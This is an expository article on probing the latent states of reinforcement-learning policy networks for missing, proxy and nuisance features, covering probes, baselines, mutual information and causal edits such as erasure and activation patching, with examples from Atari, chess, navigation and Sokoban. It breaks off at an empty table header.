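# Probing the internal representations of policy networks for missing features and biases

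## What a policy network computes and what a probe measures

A policy network is a neural network that maps an agent's observations to actions. The agent may be a player in an Atari game, a character in a maze or a robot arm that sorts cubes. Between observation and action, the network computes a long list of intermediate numbers. Training shapes these numbers, and no engineer assigns them a meaning in advance. They may leave out something the task requires, such as whether a door is closed. They may also include something that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall, and the policy may act on it. Researchers look for such faults with probes, which are small models that predict a chosen fact about the world from the network's internal numbers.

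### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. Training adjusts it so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

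Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so a faster route scores higher.

This training procedure does not specify which features of a scene matter. If an agent can collect its reward without representing the door, it will usually not learn to represent it. The same is true of the many robot policies that learn from recorded demonstrations instead of reward, because their training error measures only how far their movements differ from the demonstrated ones.

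The state is how the environment really is, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. The two often differ. In Murphy's example, a single image of a door could come from many places in a building, and the agent may need to act differently in each.

### Encoder, latent state and head

A policy network usually has two parts. The encoder turns the observation o into a shorter vector of activations z, the latent state, and the head turns the latent state into an output. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a composition of two functions. With z for the latent state, it reads

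zₜ = φ(oₜ), aₜ = ψ(zₜ)

where φ is the encoder, ψ the head and a the action. The head has no other access to the world. Two situations that produce the same z get the same action, or the same odds over actions where the policy picks at random.

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues trained agents of this kind on the Atari game Pong in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each input consisted of four greyscale images of 164 by 82 pixels, or nearly 54,000 numbers. The encoder was a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and the head was a small fully connected network. Researchers partly choose where the encoder ends and the head begins in a deep network, since they can take the activations after any layer as z and call everything later the head.

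Many training methods use two outputs, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate helps determine during training whether an action turned out better than expected. In the agents of Hüyük and colleagues, the actor and critic share one encoder. A probe may therefore find a feature in the shared latent state because the critic uses it, even if the actor does not.

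When a single observation is not enough, the network needs a memory. The simplest remedy is to feed it the last few images at once, as the Pong agents did, but anything older is then out of reach. A recurrent network keeps a vector h and updates it at every step:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = o(hₜ)

Here u is the update function, o the output function and y the output. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studies agents whose input x consists of the previous action and the new observation. The vector h serves as the latent state and can retain some information about something that left the camera's view long ago. In theory the agent could act optimally based on the belief, the probability distribution over the true state given everything observed so far, but computing it exactly is rarely feasible.

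Some robot tasks depend entirely on such a memory. *MotionMEM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the robot must press a button when a moving cube reaches its target for, say, the fourth time. Images taken one cycle apart are nearly identical, so the robot needs the history to tell the third pass from the fourth.

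### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image classifiers. Each probe was a linear classifier trained to predict an image's class from the activations of one layer. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the probes' error fell at almost every block of layers, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last.

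They also used probes to diagnose a fault. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around its first half. The network then trained successfully, so its training error did not reveal a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half. Research on policies has the same aim, but its probes predict facts about the environment instead of image classes.

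For a policy the procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the policy network, so that fitting the probe cannot change it.
2. Run the policy for many episodes. At each step i, record the latent state zᵢ and the true value yᵢ of the property in question, which a simulator can usually supply.
3. Set some episodes aside. On the rest, find the matrix W and the vector b for which ŷ = Wz + b comes closest to y.
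4. Score the predictions ŷ on the episodes set aside.

If y is a class, such as open or closed, Wz + b gives one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If y is a quantity, such as a distance, least squares fits W and b.

The training and test data have to be split by episode rather than by step, because neighbouring steps are almost identical and a probe fitted on step 40 will do well on step 41 simply because the two are so similar. Fu and colleagues divided the episodes into five groups and predicted each group with a probe fitted on the other four. They also reduced each latent vector to its 64 main directions of variation before fitting. Alain and Bengio had warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit even random labels, which makes its result meaningless.

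For classes the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. It can mislead when one class is common. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore reports recovery, the share of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

Suppose a door is open in 800 of 1,000 held-out steps and a probe is right in 900, for an accuracy of 90%. Always guessing "open" would give an accuracy of 80%, so recovery is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the door were open half the time, the same 90% would give a recovery of 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the probe does no better than the constant guess, and 1 means it is always right.

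The usual score for probes that predict quantities is R², which *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) gives as 1 − SSE/SST. SSE is the sum of the squared prediction errors on the test data, and SST is the sum of the squared differences between the true values and their mean. If the true distances are 1, 2 and 3 metres and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then SSE is 0.5, SST is 2, and R² is 0.75. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, and a worse predictor gives a negative R².

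An average R² can hide a missing feature. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) reports the mean R² over 24 physical quantities, including orientations, velocities and height. A mean of 0.90 could come from 23 quantities at 0.94 and one at zero. Reporting R² separately for each quantity is safer. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits one probe per coordinate, although it probes networks that predict the environment, not policies. It splits each angle into its sine and cosine, which is sensible because 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers but close as directions.

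A property is decodable if a given probe predicts it clearly better than the probe's baselines, such as the same probe on an untrained network. Decodability depends on the probe because a linear probe can miss a property that a small neural network would find in the same vector, and some researchers fit both.

In the button task, Fu and colleagues used a probe to decode the number of passes so far. They tested it on pairs of moments one cycle apart and scored a pair as correct only if the probe got both moments right. It did so in 89 to 96% of pairs for a policy whose memory recorded motion, and in 54 to 68% for one whose memory held only sampled images. These results alone don't show whether the button press depended on the count.

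### Mutual information

Probes measure how well one kind of model can read a property. Mutual information measures how much the latent state has to do with the property at all, whatever the reader. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = Σ p(y, z) log₂ [ p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. Suppose that Y is the state of a door and Z is a single unit in the network, which is either on or off. Their joint probabilities are as follows.

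| | Unit on | Unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Door closed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row and each column adds up to 0.5. If the door and the unit were independent, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), which comes to 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits. Observing the unit reduces uncertainty about the door from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. A probe on this unit would be right 80% of the time and reach a recovery of 0.6, so recovery and mutual information are not interchangeable.

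Unlike probe accuracy, mutual information cannot increase as a signal is processed. If X influences Y and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Each layer of a policy network can therefore only preserve or lose information about the environment. The latent state of a policy without memory cannot contain more of this information than the observation did, while for a recurrent policy the limit is set by the whole history of observations and actions.

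Alain and Bengio found that probes did better in deeper layers, even though those layers hold less information, because the information is in a more convenient form. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw file data. The printout contains more information, but nobody could interpret it quickly enough to be warned of the lion. Similarly, what a head with few layers can use depends on the form of the information as well as the amount.

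Mutual information is also hard to measure when a latent state has a hundred continuous values, because they do not fit in a two-by-two table. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find a lower bound on the mutual information. A low bound may result from a weak estimator or from a lack of information.

### Where a feature gets lost or misused

A hypothetical robot carries parcels through an office building. Its shortest route goes through a door, and when the door is closed, it should turn around and take a longer route. Instead, it drives up to the closed door and stops. Several faults could explain this.

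The robot may never have observed the door, for example because its camera points at the floor. In that case, no change to the network will help unless another clue reveals the door's state, or the robot passed the door earlier and has a memory. Alternatively, the camera image may show the door clearly, but the encoder produces the same latent state whether the door is open or closed. In both cases, the closed door is a missing feature, a property that good action depends on but that the latent state does not make available to the head. No head could do well with such a latent state. A probe on the latent state would stay near the majority rate, and a second probe on the camera image would help show whether the problem is in the camera or the encoder.

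The feature may also be encoded but unused. A probe can decode the state of the door almost perfectly, but the robot drives on regardless, so the fault is in the network's head. Allchin similarly distinguishes a "perception gap", where a network could represent the state but the trained policy fails to, from a "planning gap", where a probe can decode the state but reward stays low. Reward looks equally poor in both cases.

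A proxy feature is a property that the policy relies on instead of the right one because the two were correlated in training. Suppose that in the training building a lamp above the door was lit whenever the door was open, and the robot learned to drive on when it saw the light. In a new building where the lamp is always lit, the robot runs into closed doors. A probe for whether the door is open will score highly on data from the training building even if the latent state encodes only the lamp, because the lamp predicts the door's state just as well there. Testing whether the latent state encodes the door or the lamp requires data in which the two disagree.

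Finally, the latent state may encode many nuisance features, which are properties that should not affect the action. The robot's encoder registers the posters on the wall and the pattern of the carpet as well as the door. When someone hangs a new poster, the latent state moves to a region that the head was not trained on, and the robot misjudges a familiar door.

Hüyük and colleagues produced the last two faults on purpose and measured them. Their agents had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. In the training mazes the colour of key and door indicated where the door was, and in the test mazes both were always grey. To divide the blame, write V(e, h) for the return that encoder e and head h achieve together, and V* for the best return possible. The loss then splits into two parts:

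loss from the encoder = V* − max V(e, h′)

loss from the head = max V(e, h′) − V(e, h)

where the maximum runs over all heads h′. In practice they kept the trained encoder, retrained the head in the test mazes and counted the gain as the head's share. What retraining the encoder as well would add was the encoder's share.

One agent could not see the door and learned to go by colour. On a scale where the worst possible loss is 1, it lost 0.84 in the test mazes, of which 0.61 came from the encoder. A second agent, which could see everything, lost 0.91, of which 0.65 came from the head. The head treated grey doors as something new, although their positions were visible. A third agent, which could not see colours, had no loss in the test mazes. All three had done well in training, with losses of 0.07 or less. The split between encoder and head varied widely from run to run, so the exact shares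 deserve less weight than the contrast between the agents.

A bias is a systematic dependence of the policy on a proxy or nuisance feature, such as the lamp or the posters. A bias can also be a fixed preference that the task does not justify, such as a habit of turning left because most training routes did.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how best to find these faults. Some take decodable information as evidence of what a policy represents, and a failed probe as a sign that something is missing. Others count only information that changes the action when an experimenter alters it inside the network. A third view, rooted in information theory, is that a good policy should discard whatever the task does not require, so many gaps in the latent state are harmless or even desirable. Researchers who are sceptical of reading internal representations prefer to test behaviour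 in well-chosen situations or to build policies that people can read directly.

Four questions divide them:

- Does a failed search show that a feature is absent?
- Does a policy use what a probe can decode from it?
- Do internal readings reveal faults that reward and behaviour hide?
- Can researchers find a missing feature that nobody has named?

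## The view that decodable information shows what a policy knows

The argument for auditing a policy with probes is that the head computes the action from the latent state, so the action cannot reflect a fact that the latent state omits. An engineer who can list the facts a task requires can test for each one. If no probe recovers a fact, the policy will probably fail in situations that depend on it, even if it has not failed yet. Similarly, Echchahed and Castro say that training cannot reach the optimal policy if the latent state holds too little information.

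A successful probe is also evidence of what a network has learned. Suppose an agent is trained on a reward that does not specify where the ball is. If a weighted sum of the network's activations gives the ball's position, and a weighted sum of raw pixels does not, then the network has learned to compute the position, most likely because this helps it to earn reward. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) adopt the working assumption that a network represents a concept if a linear probe can predict the concept from one of the network's layers.

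The method is also practical because an audit scores each variable separately, which gives researchers a better idea of what to repair than return, a single number for the whole agent.

### The audit step by step

The list of variables should come from the task. For each candidate, the auditor can ask whether the right action would change if only that variable changed. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) lists about 300 variables for 22 games. It groups them into the position of the player's character, the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the positions of everything else, displays such as the score and the clock, and a remainder that includes the room number in one game and each brick in another.

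The simulator supplies the labels. An Atari console stores a game's state in 128 bytes of memory, and Anand and colleagues used annotated versions of the games' code to find which byte holds which variable. They dropped variables that rarely change, since a constant guess would usually be right.

A probe's score also depends on the choice of episodes. Allchin warns that a score on the policy's own episodes reflects both how well the latent state tracks a variable and how narrow a range of states the policy visits. A second probe on episodes of random play helps to separate the two. McGrath and colleagues instead used one fixed set of positions from human games for every version of AlphaZero, so that any change in the score had to come from the network.

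The auditor then records the activations of several layers, because a variable may be easy to read in one and hard to read in another. After splitting the data by episode and removing duplicates, the auditor fits the same type of probe to every variable and layer. A penalty on large weights keeps a probe with thousands of inputs from fitting noise. The auditor then converts the scores to recovery, compares them with baselines and ranks the variables. The lowest-ranked variables are candidates for missing features.

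### What a good score has to beat

A recovery score of 0.9 is less impressive if the variable is plainly visible in the input. The auditor checks for this by fitting the same probe to the raw input. If the probe does equally well there, the network has just passed the variable along. The head can still use the variable, but the score is not evidence of learning.

An untrained network is often a harder baseline to beat. Its random weights still turn an image into many mixed features, and a linear probe can often find a useful combination of them. Information that a probe can recover from the untrained network can't be attributed to training.

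To measure the score when there is nothing to find, the auditor permutes the labels across steps, refits the probe and tests it on held-out data. Recovery should be about zero or below, and a higher value suggests an error in the procedure. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports every probe's error relative to a shuffled-label control.

Shuffling does not reveal how much a probe can memorise, because memorised noise is useless on new data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes read the activations of a language model and assigned each word in a text one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that every occurrence of the word had the same arbitrary tag in the training and test data.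 A probe can only succeed at this by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the control tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy barely changed.

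*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control labels look nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises the tag for each word. Control tasks are still used, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes, and Allchin applies a check of this kind to policies.

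For a policy, an auditor can assign random labels to places or time steps instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly gives all states at the same position in a language model's chain of thought one fixed random label. An auditor of a robot could randomly label each square metre of floor "open" or "closed". If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be predicting the real labels from the robot's location, based on which doors are usually shut there.

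### An invented audit

Suppose engineers audit the parcel robot that drives up to closed doors and stops. They list four variables: which of four corridors the robot is in, whether it has a parcel on board, whether a person is within two metres, and whether the door ahead is closed. The numbers below are invented. The last five columns show how well each variable can be recovered, first from the robot's own latent state and then from the comparisons.

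| Variable | Commonest class | Accuracy | Robot's latent state | Raw image | Untrained encoder | Control labels | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on board | 50% | 97% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Corridor | 40% | 94% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Person nearby | 90% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Door closed | 80% | 81% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

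An accuracy of 81% for the door does not look alarming, but the constant guess already gives 80%, so recovery is only 0.05.

The parcel ranks first, but its result is the least informative for the engineers because the parcel fills the lower edge of every image and can be recovered almost as well from raw pixels. The corridor and the person are much easier to read from the robot's latent state than from the image or from random weights, which means that training has made this information more accessible.

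The door must be visible in the image, since an encoder trained directly on the door labels scores 0.80. Even an encoder with random weights preserves enough information about the door to score 0.40. The robot's encoder scores 0.05, so training seems to have removed that information from the latent state or made it much harder to decode. The engineers conclude that the door is a missing feature and that the robot needs a better-trained encoder rather than a new camera.

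Researchers should also check the sample size. The held-out data may contain 2,000 steps, but if these come from 40 episodes and the door never changes during an episode, there are only 40 independent examples of a door.

### Atari agents

Anand and colleagues carried out this kind of audit on a large scale, mainly to compare methods for training encoders without reward. For each variable, they trained a linear classifier on 35,000 frames, with one class for each of the 256 values a byte can take, and tested it on 10,000. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions for a class that are right with the share of that class's cases the classifier finds. On frames from random play, the average F1 was 0.14 for always guessing the most common value, 0.44 for an untrained network, 0.68 for their own training method, and 0.82 for an encoder trained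 on the labels. The untrained network therefore closed over 40% of the gap between the constant guess and the best result.

The results for single variables are more instructive than the averages. In the game Boxing, an established method that trains an encoder to match each moment with what follows it scored 0.79 on the on-screen clock, but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's horizontal and vertical position. The encoder could meet the training objective using the clock alone, so it learned little else.

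In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed policies they had trained for 50 million frames with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. The untrained network scored higher in 20 of the 22 games. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training on reward made the game state harder to decode.

Two of the games show why this result is difficult to interpret. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored a point, and its F1 score was 0.07, against 0.68 for random weights. This fits the view, which predicts that a failing agent's latent state will lack the relevant variables. In Pong, however, the F1 score was just 0.09, although the agent won by the maximum of 21 points. The agent can hardly have won without encoding any information about the ball, so the probe probably missed something.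 Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Do probe scores predict performance?

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier audits had not shown that better probe scores are associated with better play. To test this, they trained nine encoders without reward on recordings of nine Atari games. They froze each encoder and fitted two linear probes, one to predict whether a reward occurred in the current state and one to predict the action that a fully trained agent took. Then they trained agents on top of each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per game, and scored their play on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

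The encoder with the lowest F1 score for reward, 52.7 out of 100, led to a playing score of 0.24. The one with the highest, 70.3, led to 0.96. To compare the two rankings, Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's rank on the probe and its rank in play. For the nine published pairs of scores, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/720 = 0.93. The probe for expert actions correlated more weakly with play, at 0.39 on the same measure and 0.57 on another. A probe took 10 minutes to run, and a training run took 8 to 12 hours.

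This is good evidence that probes can help choose an encoder. It is weaker evidence that they can help audit a finished policy, because the nine encoders were closely related and the agents could not change them. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether a low score for one variable, such as an enemy's position, harms play.

Researchers still train probes to predict actions. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* combines its probe for physical quantities with one that predicts the agent's six-dimensional action. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) fits an action probe to each layer of a vision-language-action model and reports a peak R² of 0.60 at layer 22.

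### Chess concepts and maps

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it would have learned any human concept in its network on its own. The network has 20 blocks of layers, followed by one head that proposes moves and another that estimates the result. McGrath and colleagues took many of the concepts they tested from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as pins and forks. They fitted linear probes to every block at many stages of training, with the raw board and random targets as controls.

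Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hard to predict early in training, but after 64,000 training steps the probe reached an R² above 0.75 from the tenth block. The opponent's checkmate threats became easier to decode with each block, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Probe scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout, and many of the poorly decoded concepts concerned pawns. Scores for others, including the difference in material, peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply, so someone auditing only the last block would have listed those concepts as missing.

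McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation of a single position can leave them out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them. A prediction error may therefore reflect a difference in how the two systems evaluate a position. McGrath and colleagues conclude that no particular R² marks the point at which a concept is present.

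In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision. Each agent received only its goal, position and heading, and had to navigate simulated houses it had never visited. The agents succeeded in 95% of episodes. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their recurrent memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 values in memory reached 96%.

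A neural network then predicted a floor plan from the same memory. The predicted plan overlapped with the true one by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans predicted from the memory of an untrained agent. The overlap is the area that both plans mark as free, divided by the area that at least one of them marks as free.

Wijmans and colleagues also copied the memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent, which had to make the same trip. On a measure of path efficiency where 100% is the shortest route, the first agent scored 63% and the second 85%. The second agent scored 13 points lower when it was given an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory instead, so the content of the memory accounts for 13 points of the 22-point gap. This experiment shows more than a probe score does, because an agent used the information to act, though not the agent that had stored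 it.

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a map in agents with a depth camera. These agents can navigate well, and the researchers conjecture that they do so with simpler strategies. If so, the task does not require a map, and a low probing score for one does not indicate a fault.

Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, show how much the interpretation of a probe's score depends on the baseline. They trained a sequence model to choose actions in a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". One version of the model received only the initial layout, the instruction and its past actions. A probe located the agent with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for an untrained model. For the type of object in every cell, the probe scored 64.4 out of 100, which is above the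 untrained model's 24.4 but below the 82.2 achieved by repeating the initial layout, because most objects never move.

The probe did beat this rule in the nine cells around the agent, by 75.2 to 39.8. An auditor should therefore compare the probe with the simplest rule that ignores the network, and score the probe separately where that rule fails. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a later study of sequence models, probes for the agent's current subgoal, which the training data don't include. Accuracy rises from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network.

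### Simulators and robot policies in 2026

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators that predict how an Atari game will continue so that an agent can practise without the real game. They are not policies, but the same baselines apply. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS gave an R² above 0.99 for the score and the paddle, 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position. Probing the raw pixels also gave over 0.99 for the score and the paddle, but −1.31 and −0.48 for the ball's position, so only the ball results are evidence of learning.

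The untrained network scored about −1.2 for every variable, even the paddle. Scores so far below that of a constant guess suggest that the probe overfitted, which makes this baseline too easy to beat.

Newer audits of policies concentrate on vision-language-action models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares several of them. One, π0.5, succeeded in 89.9% of 1,000 trials, but a linear probe on the part that generates movements predicts the state with an R² of only 0.45. For scale, the paper also divides a probe's R² by the R² of an oracle. This ratio is 0.58 for another model, SmolVLA.

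*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses better test cases. Its probe predicts which object the robot should pick up. Each of ten scenes comes with six different instructions, so "ketchup" may change to "milk" while the picture stays the same, and the probe cannot infer the target from the scene. As the title indicates, even when the target can be decoded, the robot may not act on it. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses probes to read the positions of objects from layer 8 of a robot policy, then uses those positions to help the robot recover from failures.

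### What follows from a low score

On this view, a low probe score shows that the policy does not know a variable, provided that the task requires the variable, the input contains it, and the probe can recover other variables from the same layer. If the probe fails under these conditions, the policy's head, which often has only a few layers, probably cannot recover the variable either.

The baselines then help to locate the cause. If even an encoder trained on the labels fails, the sensors may be inadequate, or the policy may need memory. If that encoder succeeds but the policy's own encoder fails, the policy's training is at fault. If an untrained encoder beats the trained one, as in most of the Atari games, the auditor should check whether the variable ever affected the reward during training.

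A low probe score means only that the variable is probably missing, since it can be present in a form that the probe cannot read. In one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position gave an R² of −0.27, while a small neural network gave 0.91. The auditor can test a low score against behaviour. If the robot's latent state does not encode whether the door is closed, the robot should act the same way in two situations that differ only in that respect. If it drives through the open door and turns around at the closed one, the audit was wrong.

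## The view that only information that changes actions counts

A probe shows only that a network's activations correlate with a fact about the world, and the head may not use that fact. Some researchers therefore count information as part of a policy only if changing it inside the network changes the action as they predicted. They look for faults the same way. If the parcel robot relies on the lamp above the door, editing only the network's representation of the lamp should make the robot drive on or stop.

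In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made this argument for language models. They removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment with a more precise method of removal. Removing parts of speech had the largest effect in layer 11, although probes read them best in earlier layers.

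### One edit in numbers

Suppose that the parcel robot can only drive on or turn around, and that its latent state consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The head gives driving on a score of 2z₁ and turning around a score of z₂. The probability of driving on depends on the difference d between the scores:

d = 2z₁ − z₂, P(drive on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

At z = (1, 1), d is 1 and the robot drives on with a probability of 73%. A probe for closed doors has the direction w = (−1, 2). Its reading, −z₁ + 2z₂, is higher when the door is closed. Adding w to the latent state gives (0, 3), where d is −3 and the probability of driving on falls to 5%.

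Another probe uses the direction (1, 2) to detect whether the floor has a carpet, and it is always right. Adding this direction to the original latent state gives (2, 3), which leaves d at 1 and the probability at 73%, so the carpet information doesn't affect the action.

A random edit might also have caused the drop from 73% to 5%. Both edits have a length of √5, and no edit of that length can shift d by more than 5 in this head. In a latent state with n numbers, a random edit of the same length typically shifts d by about 5/√n. For n = 2 this is 3.5, only slightly less than the shift of 4 from the door edit. For n = 32 it would be 0.9, and a shift of 4 would be strong evidence. Real heads are not linear, and a large edit in any direction can make them malfunction, so researchers have to measure the effect of random edits of equal size.

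### Adding, erasing and copying

To add a feature, researchers fit a probe and take its weights w for the class they want. They run the policy again, replace the chosen layer's activation z with z + αw, where α sets the strength of the edit, and let the remaining layers compute the action. They predict the resulting action in advance, count how often the predicted action occurs, and repeat the procedure with random directions of the same length.

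Erasing a feature removes everything that the latent state contains along w:

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w

In the robot's case, w·z is 1 and w·w is 5, so z′ is (1.2, 0.6). The probe's reading is now zero whether the door is open or closed. The robot drives on with a probability of 86%, because the erased information had made it more likely to turn around.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, describe a full test of this kind. Researchers check that a probe can read the property before they erase it and that a new probe cannot read it afterwards. Then they compare the loss in performance with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. Finally, they give the network the correct labels and check whether its performance recovers.

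They ran this test on BERT with 45 grammatical tags. An older method, which fits and removes one probe after another, removed 765 directions and reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 15%. Removing 765 random directions reduced accuracy even further, to 5%, so the drop to 15% isn't evidence that BERT uses the tags. A newer method removes only 45 directions, each of which separates the average activations for one tag from the average for the rest. This reduced accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%.

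In copying, usually called activation patching, researchers run the policy at a closed door and store its activations, then run it at an open door and replace some of its activations with the stored ones. If the robot turns around, the copied activations were enough to cause the turn. Researchers should copy only a small part of the latent state, since copying all of it would always copy the action as well. As a control, they should also copy the same part from another situation with an open door, which should not change what the robot does.

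*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the methods complement each other because erasing information tests whether behaviour depends on it, while copying information tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers have used these methods on agents that solve puzzles, run through mazes or track a hidden automaton.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of its rules. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

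Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent plans using two concepts. Agent Approach Direction is the direction the agent will next move when it steps onto a given square. Box Push Direction is the direction it will next push a box off that square. Each concept labels every square as up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe the agent's future moves, so they are only known once the episode is over.

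For each layer and concept, Bush and colleagues fitted a 1x1 probe, which uses the 32 activations at the square itself, and a 3x3 probe, which also uses those at the eight neighbouring squares. With 160 and 1,440 weights, the probes are too small to do much planning themselves. As a baseline, the researchers fitted the same probes to the raw observation. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the four directions, using the second layer.

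| Probe and input | Agent Approach Direction | Box Push Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1x1, agent's activations | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 1x1, raw observation | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| 3x3, agent's activations | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| 3x3, raw observation | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

Including the neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot but made little difference to the probes on the agent's activations. This suggests the agent stores its plan for each square at that square. However, an untrained network of the same design would have been a harder baseline to beat, because its layers also carry information from one square to another.

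Bush and colleagues also considered whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves. They fitted probes with 10,240 weights to a whole layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did not do much better than probes fitted to the raw observation, so the researchers rejected the idea.

To test whether the agent follows the plan that the probes decode, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 levels where the agent can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short option. The researchers changed its plan by adding a probe's weights for a class k to the activations g at a square:

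g′ = g + wₖ

At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five probes.

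| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
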